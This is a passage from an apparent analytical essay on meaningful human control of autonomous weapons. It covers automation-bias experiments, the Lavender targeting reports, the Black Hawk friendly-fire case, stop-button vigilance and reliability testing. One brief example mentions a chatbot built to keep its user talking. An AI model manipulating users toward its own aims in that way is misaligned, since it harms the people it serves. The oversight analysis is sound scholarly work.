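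Douer and Meyer intend the number for comparing designs before they are built, not as a complete account of moral responsibility. Their only assumption about meaningful control is that it requires some causal contribution from the human. The model also assumes that the person and the machine behave in a statistically stable way, and it doesn't account for time. An operator who must approve each attack and one who can only veto it therefore get the same score if they make the same choices, even if one has an hour to decide and the other has five seconds.

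### Better machines and smaller shares

To apply the model to weapons, Douer and Meyer imagine an ideal operator who is rational, knows how accurate the machine is, and sees evidence independent of the machine's. They measure how well she and the machine can each tell targets from non-targets by their "sensitivity", the number of standard deviations between the average reading for a target and the average reading for a non-target. An observer with no bias either way is right about 69% of the time at a sensitivity of 1, and about 87% of the time at 2.3.

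The ideal operator relies on the machine more as it improves. Once its sensitivity is more than twice hers, her share of the influence falls below 20%, and at more than three times it is close to zero. But if she thinks killing a civilian is far worse than the machine's designers assumed, she will trust its recommendations less, and her share can rise from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. An operator who cared far less about civilians than the designers did would gain influence in the same way.

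Real people don't follow the ideal exactly. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who played factory inspectors and judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. An automatic system showed its own verdict with a red or green light. Half of the students had a hard version of the task (sensitivity 1), and the other half had an easier one (sensitivity 2.3). Each student worked with both a weak system (sensitivity 1) and an accurate one (sensitivity 2.3).

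| Student's task | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easier | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Easier | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly good except for students who had the hard task and the accurate system. They should have followed the light almost every time, but they kept overruling it, which gave them a larger share in the decisions and made the decisions worse. Together with the system they reached a sensitivity of only 2.0, when the system alone would have reached 2.3.

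If a machine is better than its operator at the task as the engineers have defined it, giving her more influence to secure human control has a drawback, because she will mostly add mistakes when she overrules it on that task. She can still be valuable if she has information the machine lacks, or if the task as defined leaves out something that matters.

### Advice from a robot that guesses

While the Tel Aviv students trusted a good system too little, people in another pair of experiments trusted a useless one too much. For *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in the laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols that marked enemies or civilian allies. One image then came back without its symbol, and they had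 to say from memory which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they could change their answer, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

The robot said it could be wrong, and its opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer 58.3% of the time in the laboratory and 67.3% of the time online. In the laboratory, 72.1% of first answers were right, but accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. Online it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. There were only two possible answers, so changing a correct answer always made it wrong, and most first answers were correct.

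A human-like appearance made little difference. Online, a plain machine that showed its opinion in a text box changed people's answers in 65.1% of disagreements, compared with 67.9% for an animated humanoid. Participants showed some moral caution, since they were less willing to change their answer if they had first identified civilians. They also kept their initial answer more often when it was right.

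Douer and Meyer's formula would give these people a surprisingly large share. In the laboratory, their final answers matched the robot's opinion in about 79% of rounds, which makes their share about 0.75 if they treated enemies and allies alike. An inspector who looked only at this number might conclude that they were firmly in charge, although they had abandoned their own judgement in most disagreements.

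Holbrook and colleagues point out that their task doesn't resemble real military procedures, and they recommend testing people with relevant experience. Their participants had no training in identifying targets, could not look at the symbol again, and never learned whether they or the robot had been right. The Tel Aviv students, by contrast, found out after every round. The drone experiments are therefore poor evidence about a trained analyst with a clear video and plenty of time. They are better evidence about people who can neither check a recommendation nor learn whether it was right, which may include an officer who approves strikes on buildings that nobody will later search.

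### Do soldiers defer less?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

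People who knew the least about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject are the most overconfident about it. But their figures include changes towards correct advice, so they measure how readily people change their answers, not how often they make mistakes. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to accept help.

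In May 2025 a team gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI.

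The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5% of cases) than when testing was still under way (4.6%). How much testing the adviser had undergone made little difference to the young members of the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, but this figure is probably misleading. The cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine kinds of round involved an AI, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, nearly all of them, so it must include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. It therefore counts a cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer as having rejected correct advice.

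The cadets are much closer to real operators than online volunteers are. They will become army officers, and West Point teaches all of them about working with AI. But the study can't show that this teaching made the difference. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and only some of them were American. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. The model adjusts for this gap, but the two groups may differ in other ways. The study also didn't require the cadets to judge hundreds of targets in a shift while under fire.

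Still, the result is evidence that deference is not inevitable. It doesn't show that being a soldier makes someone immune, since the army had trained the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado to trust their system. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people miss more of a machine's errors when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, so a weapon that is nearly always right may be the hardest to supervise.

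The crew of USS Vincennes disregarded a correct altitude from Aegis, which could not identify aircraft types. Kahn and colleagues, who use the case as an example of the opposite error, wrongly say that the crew rejected the system's correct identification of an airliner.

### Advice about values

Deciding how many civilians to endanger to save soldiers may have no right answer, unlike identifying an aircraft. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied advice on such decisions in *Robots in the moral loop*. For three months, 62 American military cadets trained in a simulated command centre, 41 with a talking robot as their assistant and 21 with a human. The cadets then had to choose among five options in an imaginary war. These ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, which would kill six million people in total, to the reverse, which would kill four million.

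After recording a first choice, each cadet read the assistant's recommendation to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 changed their choice. The assistant then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even though more people would die, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their first choice.

The robot was no more persuasive than the human adviser, so the experiment doesn't show that cadets are especially susceptible to machines. Of the 41 cadets the robot advised, 20 changed their minds, as did 10 of the 21 advised by the human. This suggests that many cadets' views on the question were unsettled enough for a short message to shift them in either direction. Some may have been reasoning well, since each message raised a real consideration. The experiment had no group that reconsidered without advice, so we can't tell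 how many would have changed their minds anyway.

The cadets averaged about 19 years old, and nobody would ask a junior operator to choose between millions of lives. But a commander who decides whether a target is worth the risk to a family next door faces a smaller version of the same trade-off. If Tossell and colleagues' result carries over, the order in which software presents the considerations could affect her decision. Their recommendation to show competing values at the same time seems wise.

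### Lavender

The best-known field case is Lavender, a system the Israeli army has used to help find suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. The officers said Lavender at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample, found the system right about 90% of the time, and approved it for wide use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target and contributed nothing except a stamp of approval. According to the report, officers did this review mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

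The army denied this, saying that it had no AI system that identified terrorists or predicted who was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine every target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, also think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

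If the officers' account is right, the check could hardly have worked. An error rate of 10% across the whole list would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. Listening for a man's voice would identify a woman marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had acquired his old phone. The approving officer would have had no information to distinguish such a man from a militant, so concentrating harder during those 20 seconds would not have helped.

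If Kahn and colleagues are right, the rules the operators applied were a bigger problem than their deference. The philosopher Miller (2025) writes that Israel appears to have used AI targeting with an extremely permissive idea of proportionality, under which an attack on one militant could put tens of civilians at extreme risk. An analyst could spend an hour on each target, identify each one correctly, and still approve such attacks.

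Records of how often analysts rejected a recommendation, and why, would help settle the dispute. The rate alone would not be enough, because an officer who rejected every woman on the list and approved every man would still have a respectable rejection rate and, by Douer and Meyer's formula, a share of responsibility above zero.

### When a stop button protects people

An operator who supervises a weapon and can only stop it needs to know when to do so. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define this requirement exactly. They write about AI systems in general, and their main example is a chatbot that wants to keep its user talking, but the definition applies to weapons too. A person is *vigilant* if

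E[U | information] < E[U if stopped | information] ⟹ H = 0

U is the value of the outcome to the human, and E[U | information] is its expected value given what she can observe and how the system will actually behave. H = 0 means that she asks the system to stop, which she does whenever letting it continue has a worse expected result than stopping it.

Take the classifier that is 95% accurate in a district where 5% of the people are combatants, so that half of the people it flags are civilians. Suppose the operator values a strike on a combatant at +1, a strike on a civilian at −20 and an aborted attack at 0. If all she knows is that the classifier has flagged somebody, the expected value of going ahead is

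0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−20) = −9.5

She must ask for a stop, because these values require one whenever the chance that the person is a civilian exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. An operator who lets the attack proceed isn't vigilant, even if her button works perfectly. Believing a brochure that promises 95% accuracy doesn't make her vigilant either, because the definition uses the true probabilities.

Carey and Everitt add two conditions. The system is *obedient* if it always stops when the person asks, and *cautious* if stopping it would never leave her worse off, on average, than a neutral outcome. They prove that a system that meets both conditions has an expected value of at least zero if its supervisor is vigilant. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant person asks the system to stop, and it obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The overall result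 is therefore at least as good as always stopping, and caution guarantees that always stopping has an expected value of at least zero.

The proof shows that a working abort link achieves little on its own. Engineers can test whether a weapon responds to a stop command by sending one, but this does not test the operator's vigilance, which depends on both the person and the situation. Stopping out of caution can also cause harm. A loitering munition may be able to break off harmlessly, but an air-defence battery that stops may let a missile through.

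Vigilance in this sense is also weaker than it sounds, because it depends on the information the operator has. Suppose only 2% of the people flagged are civilians. The expected value of each attack is then 0.98 − 0.40, or +0.58, so an operator who sees nothing but the flag may let every attack proceed and still be vigilant. If she had a camera, she would have to stop the attacks in which it showed a white sheet. An army could therefore reduce the number of attacks its operators must stop by showing them less. The theorem would still hold, since the attacks do more good than harm on average by her values, but it would not protect a person with a white sheet whom she can't see.

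The result also depends on those values. An operator who gave no weight to civilian deaths would never have to ask for a stop to prevent them, so the definition can protect civilians only if U includes what happens to them.

Psychologists use "vigilance" to mean the ability to keep paying attention. Norman Mackworth, who studied radar watchkeeping during the Second World War, found that people watching for rare signals miss noticeably more of them after about half an hour. An operator who would recognise every reason to stop if it appeared early in a watch may overlook some of them an hour later.

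### The case for operators

Miller gives the fullest recent argument for keeping operators in control. He argues that only humans can respond to moral reasons as moral reasons. A machine can respond only to physical features that stand in for them, as when it follows a rule to shoot at armed, two-legged figures in light-blue uniforms when no other two-legged figures are nearby. Learning may improve the rule, but in Miller's view it doesn't give the machine any grasp of innocence or mercy. Applying the principles of war also takes judgement each time, because what counts as proportionate depends partly on what is morally at stake in the battle.

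Miller would prohibit weapons that nobody can override after launch. Where practical, he prefers that a human analyst verify each target the software finds and that an operator then start the attack. He accepts a weapon that attacks unless someone overrides it, provided people have enough time and information to make a reasonably reliable moral judgement about each target.

When a large wave of aircraft attacks, nobody can judge each one separately, and Miller thinks it is enough that someone can stop the whole defence before it starts or while it is running. A single fast attacker with civilians close by poses a worse problem. The operator may be physically able to press the override but have no time to decide whether she should. If she doesn't use the weapon, the attacker may kill a great many people. Miller calls this a dilemma and thinks the answer may depend on the situation.

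Miller's conditions are sensible, and they explain why the officer with 20 seconds seems so different from a fighter pilot who has as little time but already understands the situation. But his central claim is about what people can do, while Holbrook and colleagues' experiments concern what they actually do. The capacity may be enough for responsibility. An operator who had the time and information to recognise a surrender but didn't bother to look is to blame for the death, just as Matilda was to blame for dancing on. But the person who surrendered needed the operator to use that capacity.

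### The case against relying on them

Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They expect future weapons to outperform people at distinguishing combatants from civilians and at estimating the harm from an attack. Operators will then contribute little, and may lose interest or interfere too much. Douer and Meyer think designers will have to choose between removing the operator and limiting the machine. If they compromise by keeping a human supervisor over an ever more capable weapon, the supervisor could be there only to satisfy a regulation.

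If the law holds an operator responsible for outcomes that she could barely affect, she becomes what some researchers call a "moral crumple zone", which absorbs the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision. She may be punished for deaths that she had no real chance to prevent, and she may blame herself for them.

This argument is strongest when the operator repeats the machine's task with the same evidence, and weaker when she has evidence of her own, as the classifier example shows. In the district where the classifier flags 95 combatants and 95 civilians, an operator with a different sensor could serve as the second, independent classifier. If she is equally accurate and trusts her own judgement, she approves about 90 combatants and 5 civilians. If she instead gives way to the machine in 58% of disagreements, as Holbrook and colleagues' laboratory participants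 did, she approves 3 more combatants and 53 more civilians. If she gives way only one time in ten, nearer the cadets' rate, she approves about 14 civilians in all.

An operator can therefore save many lives even when she is no more accurate than the machine, but the benefit quickly disappears if she defers to it. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they receive the machine's advice, or giving the advice only on request. Similar measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. They may not be enough for targeting, because most of the drone participants deferred to the robot even though they had committed to an answer before it gave its advice. They had only a fading memory of a symbol to check that advice against. The West Point cadets, who could compare the shape of a wing with a guide, mostly kept to what they had seen.

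## Control by a whole organisation

An operator who checks a machine's advice depends on evidence, training and rules from other people. Engineers and philosophers have both extended their accounts of control to include those people. Engineers ask whether each level of an organisation keeps the level below it within safe limits, while philosophers ask whose reasons the whole arrangement responds to.

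### Safety as a control problem

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, treats accidents as failures of control, because people can die in a complex system even when every component works as designed. Engineers have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of failures, such as a broken valve followed by an operator's mistake. Leveson's model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), starts from safety constraints, which are limits on behaviour that somebody or something must enforce. For example, a train's doors must not close on a passenger. Regulators pass constraints down to companies, managers pass them to engineers and operators, and operators or computers apply them to machines. Feedback, such as measurements, audits and incident reports, travels back up.

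Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* gives four conditions for control. A controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process below, a way to observe it, and a model of its current state and how that state can change. The first three correspond to the reference value, controllability and observability of an ordinary control loop. If the model is wrong, a competent person with working equipment can still give a dangerous order. In several major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators saw an indication that a valve had moved when it had not. The indicator showed only that the valve had electrical power, so the operators had a false model of the plant.

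### Two helicopters over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives through a no-fly zone, where a coalition kept out Iraqi aircraft to protect Kurds. The fighters had arrived to check the zone for hostile aircraft. The lead pilot found the helicopters on radar, got no reliable electronic identification, flew past once and mistook them for Hinds, a Russian helicopter that Iraq used. He shot down one and his wingman shot down the other. The weather was clear, and an AWACS, a radar aircraft that tracks and directs other aircraft, was responsible for both the fighters and the helicopters.

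*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, begins with the equipment. The pilots could have enforced the constraint against firing on friendly aircraft by talking to one another, but the fighters had new jam-resistant radios and the helicopters did not. The F-15 pilots had orders to switch to an older radio mode for several other types of aircraft, but not for Black Hawks. The helicopters were also transmitting the identification code for flights outside the zone, because nobody had told their crews that there was a separate code inside it. The official accident board blamed this code for the lack of an electronic reply. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress, found that the fighters should have received a reply to some of their queries whatever the code, and nobody has explained why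 they did not.

The pilots had to identify an aircraft before firing and report anything unidentified to a command officer aboard the AWACS, who could stop an attack. Their model of the situation was wrong, since almost everyone had told them there were no friendly helicopters in the zone. Their training pictures showed Black Hawks from the ground and without the external fuel tanks that made these two look more like Hinds. The feedback was poor as well. The lead pilot told GAO that he looked at the helicopters for three or four seconds. He asked the wingman to confirm, and the wingman answered "tally two". The wingman later said he meant only that he could see two helicopters, but the lead pilot took this as confirmation and didn't contact the command officer.

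He had time to do so. The mission director said the fighters could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and returned before the slow helicopters left the zone. The task force commander suspected that rivalry contributed to the haste, because two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s, and the F-16 pilots might have claimed the kill.

The AWACS crew had to track every aircraft and warn the fighters about friendly ones. One controller knew that the helicopters had taken off again after a stop, but thought they were still near the edge of the zone. He didn't recognise or look up the code word their crews had given him for their destination. By custom he kept control of helicopters himself, so the controller responsible for the zone didn't know they were there. The helicopter symbol disappeared from the screens when mountains blocked the signal. At one point the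 surveillance officer put an arrow on a colleague's screen to ask about the symbol, but the colleague didn't respond and the arrow vanished after 60 seconds. Yet recordings show that the AWACS received uninterrupted friendly signals from the helicopters for two minutes, ending about two minutes before the shootdown. As on USS Vincennes, the equipment had received information that the people who needed it did not use.

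It was the crew's first day working together. They had trained in one simulator session instead of the required two, and the list of friendly aircraft used in that session omitted Black Hawks. The Air Force had put two experienced staff members on board to help them, but one was on a break in the galley and the other was reading and napping in the rest area.

At the next level, commanders had to make sure that the Army and the Air Force worked from the same information. An official exception let the Black Hawks enter the zone before the fighters had checked it, but nobody told the F-15 pilots. The task force commander thought that every squadron received the helicopters' flight times, because he flew F-16s and had seen the times in F-16 briefings. The head of that F-16 squadron had gone out of his way to get them, so the briefings gave the commander misleading feedback about the other squadrons.

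He had also noticed that his staff included no F-15 pilot and had asked a higher commander for one several times. The higher commander said he couldn't spare one. In this case the feedback did reach the higher commander, but no corrective action followed until after the accident, when an F-15 pilot joined the staff.

### What the constraint leaves out

The analysis by Leveson and colleagues explains much more of the accident than the pilots' mistake does. Replacing both pilots would have left the next pair with the same radios, missing flight times and untrained AWACS crew. But anyone who looks for a missing constraint after an accident will almost always find one, and the analysis doesn't establish which repair would have saved the helicopters. GAO thought it hard to predict whether even a direct call to the command officer would have changed the outcome.

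The choice of constraint also matters morally. Leveson and colleagues define the hazard as firing on friendly aircraft, so the same attack after the same hurried look would not have violated their constraint if the helicopters had been Iraqi. The lead pilot told GAO that the helicopters were not acting in a hostile way, and that even Hinds could have been Syrian or Iranian. The coalition's rules also required pilots to consider whether an aircraft was in distress or carrying defectors. An analyst who defined the hazard as killing people who pose no threat would have reason to consider those crews too.

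### Whether anyone met the tracing condition

Tracing requires one person in a position to understand both the system and their own responsibility for its effects. The lead pilot comes closest to meeting this requirement. He knew what his missiles would do and how briefly he had looked. The accident board had evidence that both pilots knew they had to report unidentified aircraft. If "the system" means the fighter and its crew, the lead pilot was in a position to understand it.

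If it means the whole operation, he was not, because he had no reason to suspect that his orders omitted two friendly helicopters. The task force commander also had a false picture of the operation, but one question to the F-15 squadron would have corrected it. The condition asks what someone was in a position to understand, so there is a good case that the commander met it. That did not protect the people in the helicopters. The tracking condition had failed, because the fighters behaved just as they would have if the helicopters had been Iraqi.

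The accident board described the cause as a chain of events, from unclear guidance by the task force to the lead pilot's misidentification and the wingman's failure to say that he hadn't identified the helicopters. The Air Force then investigated 14 officers and court-martialled only one, the AWACS senior director who supervised the controllers, for dereliction of duty. The court acquitted him. Most of the others, including both pilots, received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling. In 1995 the Air Force's chief of staff disqualified the pilots from flying duties for three years and barred three of the AWACS crew from controlling aircraft for at least three years. Snook writes in *Friendly Fire* that "no culprit emerged".

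Three inquiry officers each gave a reason for not bringing more serious charges. One advised against charging the AWACS crew with negligent homicide because the pilots' misidentification was an independent and unforeseeable act. That is hard to accept, since preventing such mistakes was part of the crew's job. Another concluded that the wingman's "tally two" gave the lead pilot good reason to believe he had confirmation, and charged the wingman with negligent homicide and dereliction of duty. The third recommended dismissing those charges. He thought the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman answered, which relieved the wingman of the duty to identify the helicopters himself. If so, the lead pilot did not rely on the answer when he announced the attack, and the case for excusing him is much weaker, but the Air Force never charged him.

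A court martial decides whether someone is legally guilty, not whether the tracing condition is met, so an acquittal doesn't show that nobody was morally responsible. Leveson wants accident models to go beyond assigning blame and help engineers learn. Her approach is better suited to preventing the next accident, but an organisation could adopt all of its recommendations and still owe the victims' families an answer about who was at fault.

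### Near and distant reasons

The philosophers Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio develop the tracking condition by comparing it with the psychologist John Michon's model of driving. Michon divided driving into three levels, each limiting the one below it: strategic planning (such as choosing a destination), tactical manoeuvres (such as overtaking) and operational control of the wheel and pedals. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think control requires more than a car responding to someone at any one of these levels. Otherwise, a passenger who merely names a destination would be in control, and so would the software that turns the wheel, although software can't bear responsibility.

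One proposal is a continuous scale of reasons, ordered by how closely each influences what the system does. An intention to brake is near, a plan to get home safely is more distant, and a society's laws and norms are more distant still. Only the order matters, so a steering command from Earth is still the nearest reason for a vehicle on Mars, even if the vehicle obeys it 14 minutes late.

The scale helps to explain a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry that its sensors failed to recognise. The car responded to its driver's near intention to leave the steering to the software, but not to his more distant plan to arrive safely. More automation could have increased his control in this sense, for instance by making the car stop when he ignored its warnings.

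Reasons at different distances can conflict, so Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a rule with two parts:

1. Respond to a near reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distant one.
2. Respond to the nearest reason that the first part allows.

In one example, John wants to drive past a road accident, but the law requires him to help. His car disables the steering wheel and pedals and pulls over.

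Suppose a lieutenant orders a drone operator to fire on the crew of a burning truck, who have raised their hands. The law of war forbids this, and it is a more distant reason than the lieutenant's order, so a drone built to give priority to the more distant reason would rightly hold fire. The same rule would have favoured caution in the incident over Iraq, where the pilot's intention to attack conflicted with a standing order to report unidentified aircraft. But nothing in the F-15 prevented the pilot from firing before he had made the report.

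The rule does worse when the nearer reason is the better one. Suppose Paul Scharre's sniper team had been under a lawful order to shoot anyone who reported its position. The order is more distant than a soldier's decision on the spot to spare the goat-herding girl, so a weapon that followed the rule would carry out the order. Reversing the rule would be worse, because a cruel operator could then override the law. For lethal force, it seems safer to let a reason at any distance stop an attack, even though this would make air defence less effective.

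Whether an order is lawful also often depends on facts that only someone near the target can see. An order to strike a house may be lawful when headquarters issues it and unlawful by the time the operator sees two families inside. Applying the law, the most distant reason on the scale, then depends on information from the operator. STAMP describes the channels that carry this information, which the scale leaves out, but it doesn't rank the reasons as the scale does.

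### Joining military planning to engineering

Umbrello (2021) argues in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* that debates about autonomous weapons pay too much attention to the person at the controls. He uses Merel Ekelhof's example of a pilot who bombs a military compound on a rainy night. Most of the control over this attack came from the specialists who planned it. Before take-off, they chose the target and the bombs, estimated the harm to civilians and checked whether the attack was legal. Clouds hid the compound from the pilot. He flew to the right area, the computer suggested when to release the bombs, and satellite positioning guided them.

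Umbrello calls planning of this kind the operational level. He combines it with a design level, where engineers build the weapon to meet the tracking and tracing conditions. Neither level is enough alone, because planners who don't understand a weapon may send it somewhere unsuitable, and engineers who don't know how armies plan may build something that responds to the wrong reasons. Umbrello would therefore put military planners on the design team from the start. He takes this approach from systems engineering, in which engineers design a system around its users' needs for its whole working life.

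He concludes that even a "fully" autonomous weapon is unproblematic if both levels work, because the army's plan always limits what it may do. He adds that such a weapon could kill civilians while still under control, if planners had accepted that number of deaths beforehand under the existing rules. If it killed more, investigators would trace the excess to its design and use.

The proposal to join the two levels is sensible, and the Black Hawk case supports it. A designer who had worked with the Army's helicopter crews would probably have learned that their radios couldn't reach the fighters. But the case also counts against Umbrello's conclusion, because the operation had detailed plans, rules and daily orders, and these wrongly indicated to the pilots that the helicopters weren't there. A plan controls a weapon only as well as it describes the place where the weapon will be used. Umbrello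 accepts that planning may be insufficient for ground weapons in changing situations. He thinks this is less of a problem for aircraft, but the pilots in this case were flying F-15s.

### What has become measurable

The most concrete progress on measuring meaningful human control has come from research on self-driving cars. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a method that Calvert and colleagues published in 2024 for scoring the tracing condition. The assessor lists the people who could influence an automated car and scores each person's ability to exert meaningful control. Calvert's 2025 framework extends this approach to autonomous systems in general and includes people far from the machine, such as regulators. He criticises an earlier autonomous weapons framework for including no one but the operator.

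How an assessor combines such scores matters a great deal. Suppose she gives each person i a score uᵢ for understanding the weapon and a score rᵢ for appreciating their own responsibility, both between 0 and 1. Tracing requires one person to have both, so a suitable overall score would be

T = maxᵢ min(uᵢ, rᵢ)

If a programmer scores 0.9 for understanding and 0.2 for responsibility, and a commander scores 0.3 and 0.9, the four scores average 0.58. But T is only 0.3, because neither person scores high on both.

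In 2026 Leveson defined risk by how well an organisation's controls can enforce the safety constraints. Engineers usually multiply the probability of a failure by its severity instead. Leveson's definition suits software, which doesn't wear out at a predictable rate. It more naturally produces a list of missing controls than a single number, and she says that scientific comparisons with older methods are only beginning. Still, such a list can be checked against facts. In March 1994, for example, an inspector could have asked each squadron whether it received the helicopters' flight times and learned that the F-15 squadron did not.

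### Control that may belong to nobody

When enough people share control of a system, perhaps no single person controls it. *Engineering a Safer World* describes how a Milstar military satellite was lost because of a typing error in the data that steered its rocket. Each group of developers thought another group was testing the software with the real data, but none was. An official familiar with the investigations into the Black Hawk shootdown, which killed 26 people, counted more than 130 separate mistakes. If each person's share was that small, it may seem unfair to hold anyone responsible for the deaths. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this kind of difficulty "the problem of many hands".

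One reply is that the organisation itself has control. Umbrello treats the military as an agent above the individual, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow that a company or a state can control a system. The response to the shootdown gives this view some support. Within a day, commanders had changed the rules for engaging helicopters and added the Black Hawks' flight times to the daily orders, and no single officer could have made all the reforms that followed. But the tracing condition requires a human being, and an organisation can reform itself without anyone in it accepting fault for the deaths.

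Leveson's approach suggests assigning every constraint to someone in advance. In 1994 the AWACS surveillance crew thought they were responsible only for unknown aircraft south of the no-fly zone, while the other controllers thought the surveillance crew were responsible everywhere. Air Force regulations supported the controllers' view. Training the two groups together might well have exposed the disagreement. Assigning responsibility is not enough, though, if the person who receives it lacks the information or authority to act, because she then becomes a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure she had little control over.

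The objection is also weaker for preventing a death than for causing one. Nobody controlled the whole sequence that led to the shootdown, but several people could probably have stopped it alone. The wingman could have said that he hadn't identified the helicopters. The controller could have looked up the code word and warned the fighter pilots, and the command officer could have told them to wait. The fact that others could also have acted doesn't reduce each person's responsibility to a 130th. Each of them had some control and had reason to think that someone else was using theirs.

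## What tests, metrics and certificates can establish

If an army makes an officer responsible for keeping a weapon away from hospitals, the officer needs evidence that it will stay away. Engineers can prove that the weapon's software meets a specification, run trials and count the failures, or monitor the weapon in use. Each method supports a different claim, and readers can't tell which claim a certificate supports if it is marked only "passed".

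### Proof about a model

A formal proof covers every behaviour that a mathematical model allows. Suppose a drone's designers want to be certain that it can't fire after receiving an abort order. Let m(k) be 1 if an abort message arrives at step k, and let g(k) be 1 if the targeting software asks to fire. The drone also stores an abort flag, c(k), which starts at 0. Two rules determine f(k), which is 1 if the warhead fires:

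c(k+1) = max(c(k), m(k))

f(k) = g(k)·(1 − c(k))

When a message arrives, the flag becomes 1 at the next step. The first rule then keeps it at 1 forever, and the second makes f(k) zero whatever the targeting software outputs. This argument covers infinitely many possible flights, which no series of trials could. It also reveals a small flaw in the design, because the drone can still fire during the step when the message arrives.

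The proof's value depends on how well the model represents the drone and the conditions it operates in. Since m(k) is 1 only if a message arrives, the proof also holds for a drone whose enemy jams every message. It also assumes that the memory holding the flag never fails, and the specification does not guarantee an operator time to send an abort order.

In 2009 researchers at the Australian laboratory NICTA completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. American engineers later installed it on an unmanned helicopter. Professional hackers who started with access to one part of the helicopter's computer could not reach the flight controls.

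Targeting is much harder to specify. Engineers could prove that a drone holds fire whenever its classifier outputs "surrendering". To prove that the classifier outputs "surrendering" whenever somebody surrenders, they would need a definition of surrender in terms of pixels, which nobody has. They can sometimes prove something narrower, for example that changing the brightness of each pixel by up to 1% will not change the classifier's label for one particular picture.

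### Three thousand clean runs

A trial doesn't need a definition in pixels, because people can look at each result and decide whether it was a failure. Let p be the probability of failure in each run, and suppose the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5%:

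(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A record of 3,000 runs without a failure supports a failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were 0.1% or higher, at most about one such series in 20 would have no failures. By the same calculation, a carmaker would need 299 runs without a failure to show a 99% success rate.

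A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the engineers would need about 4,700 runs to support the same 0.1%. They also have to report every series, because a manufacturer whose weapon fails once in 1,000 runs could carry out 20 series of 3,000 runs and have about a 64% chance of completing at least one without a failure.

Even a failure rate of 0.1% may be too high for a weapon used in large numbers. Ukraine reportedly used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and a 0.1% failure rate would mean about ten failures. Supporting a rate of one in a million takes three million runs without a failure. No army can fly that many, so engineers run most of them in simulation, where the result again depends on a model.

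### When conditions change

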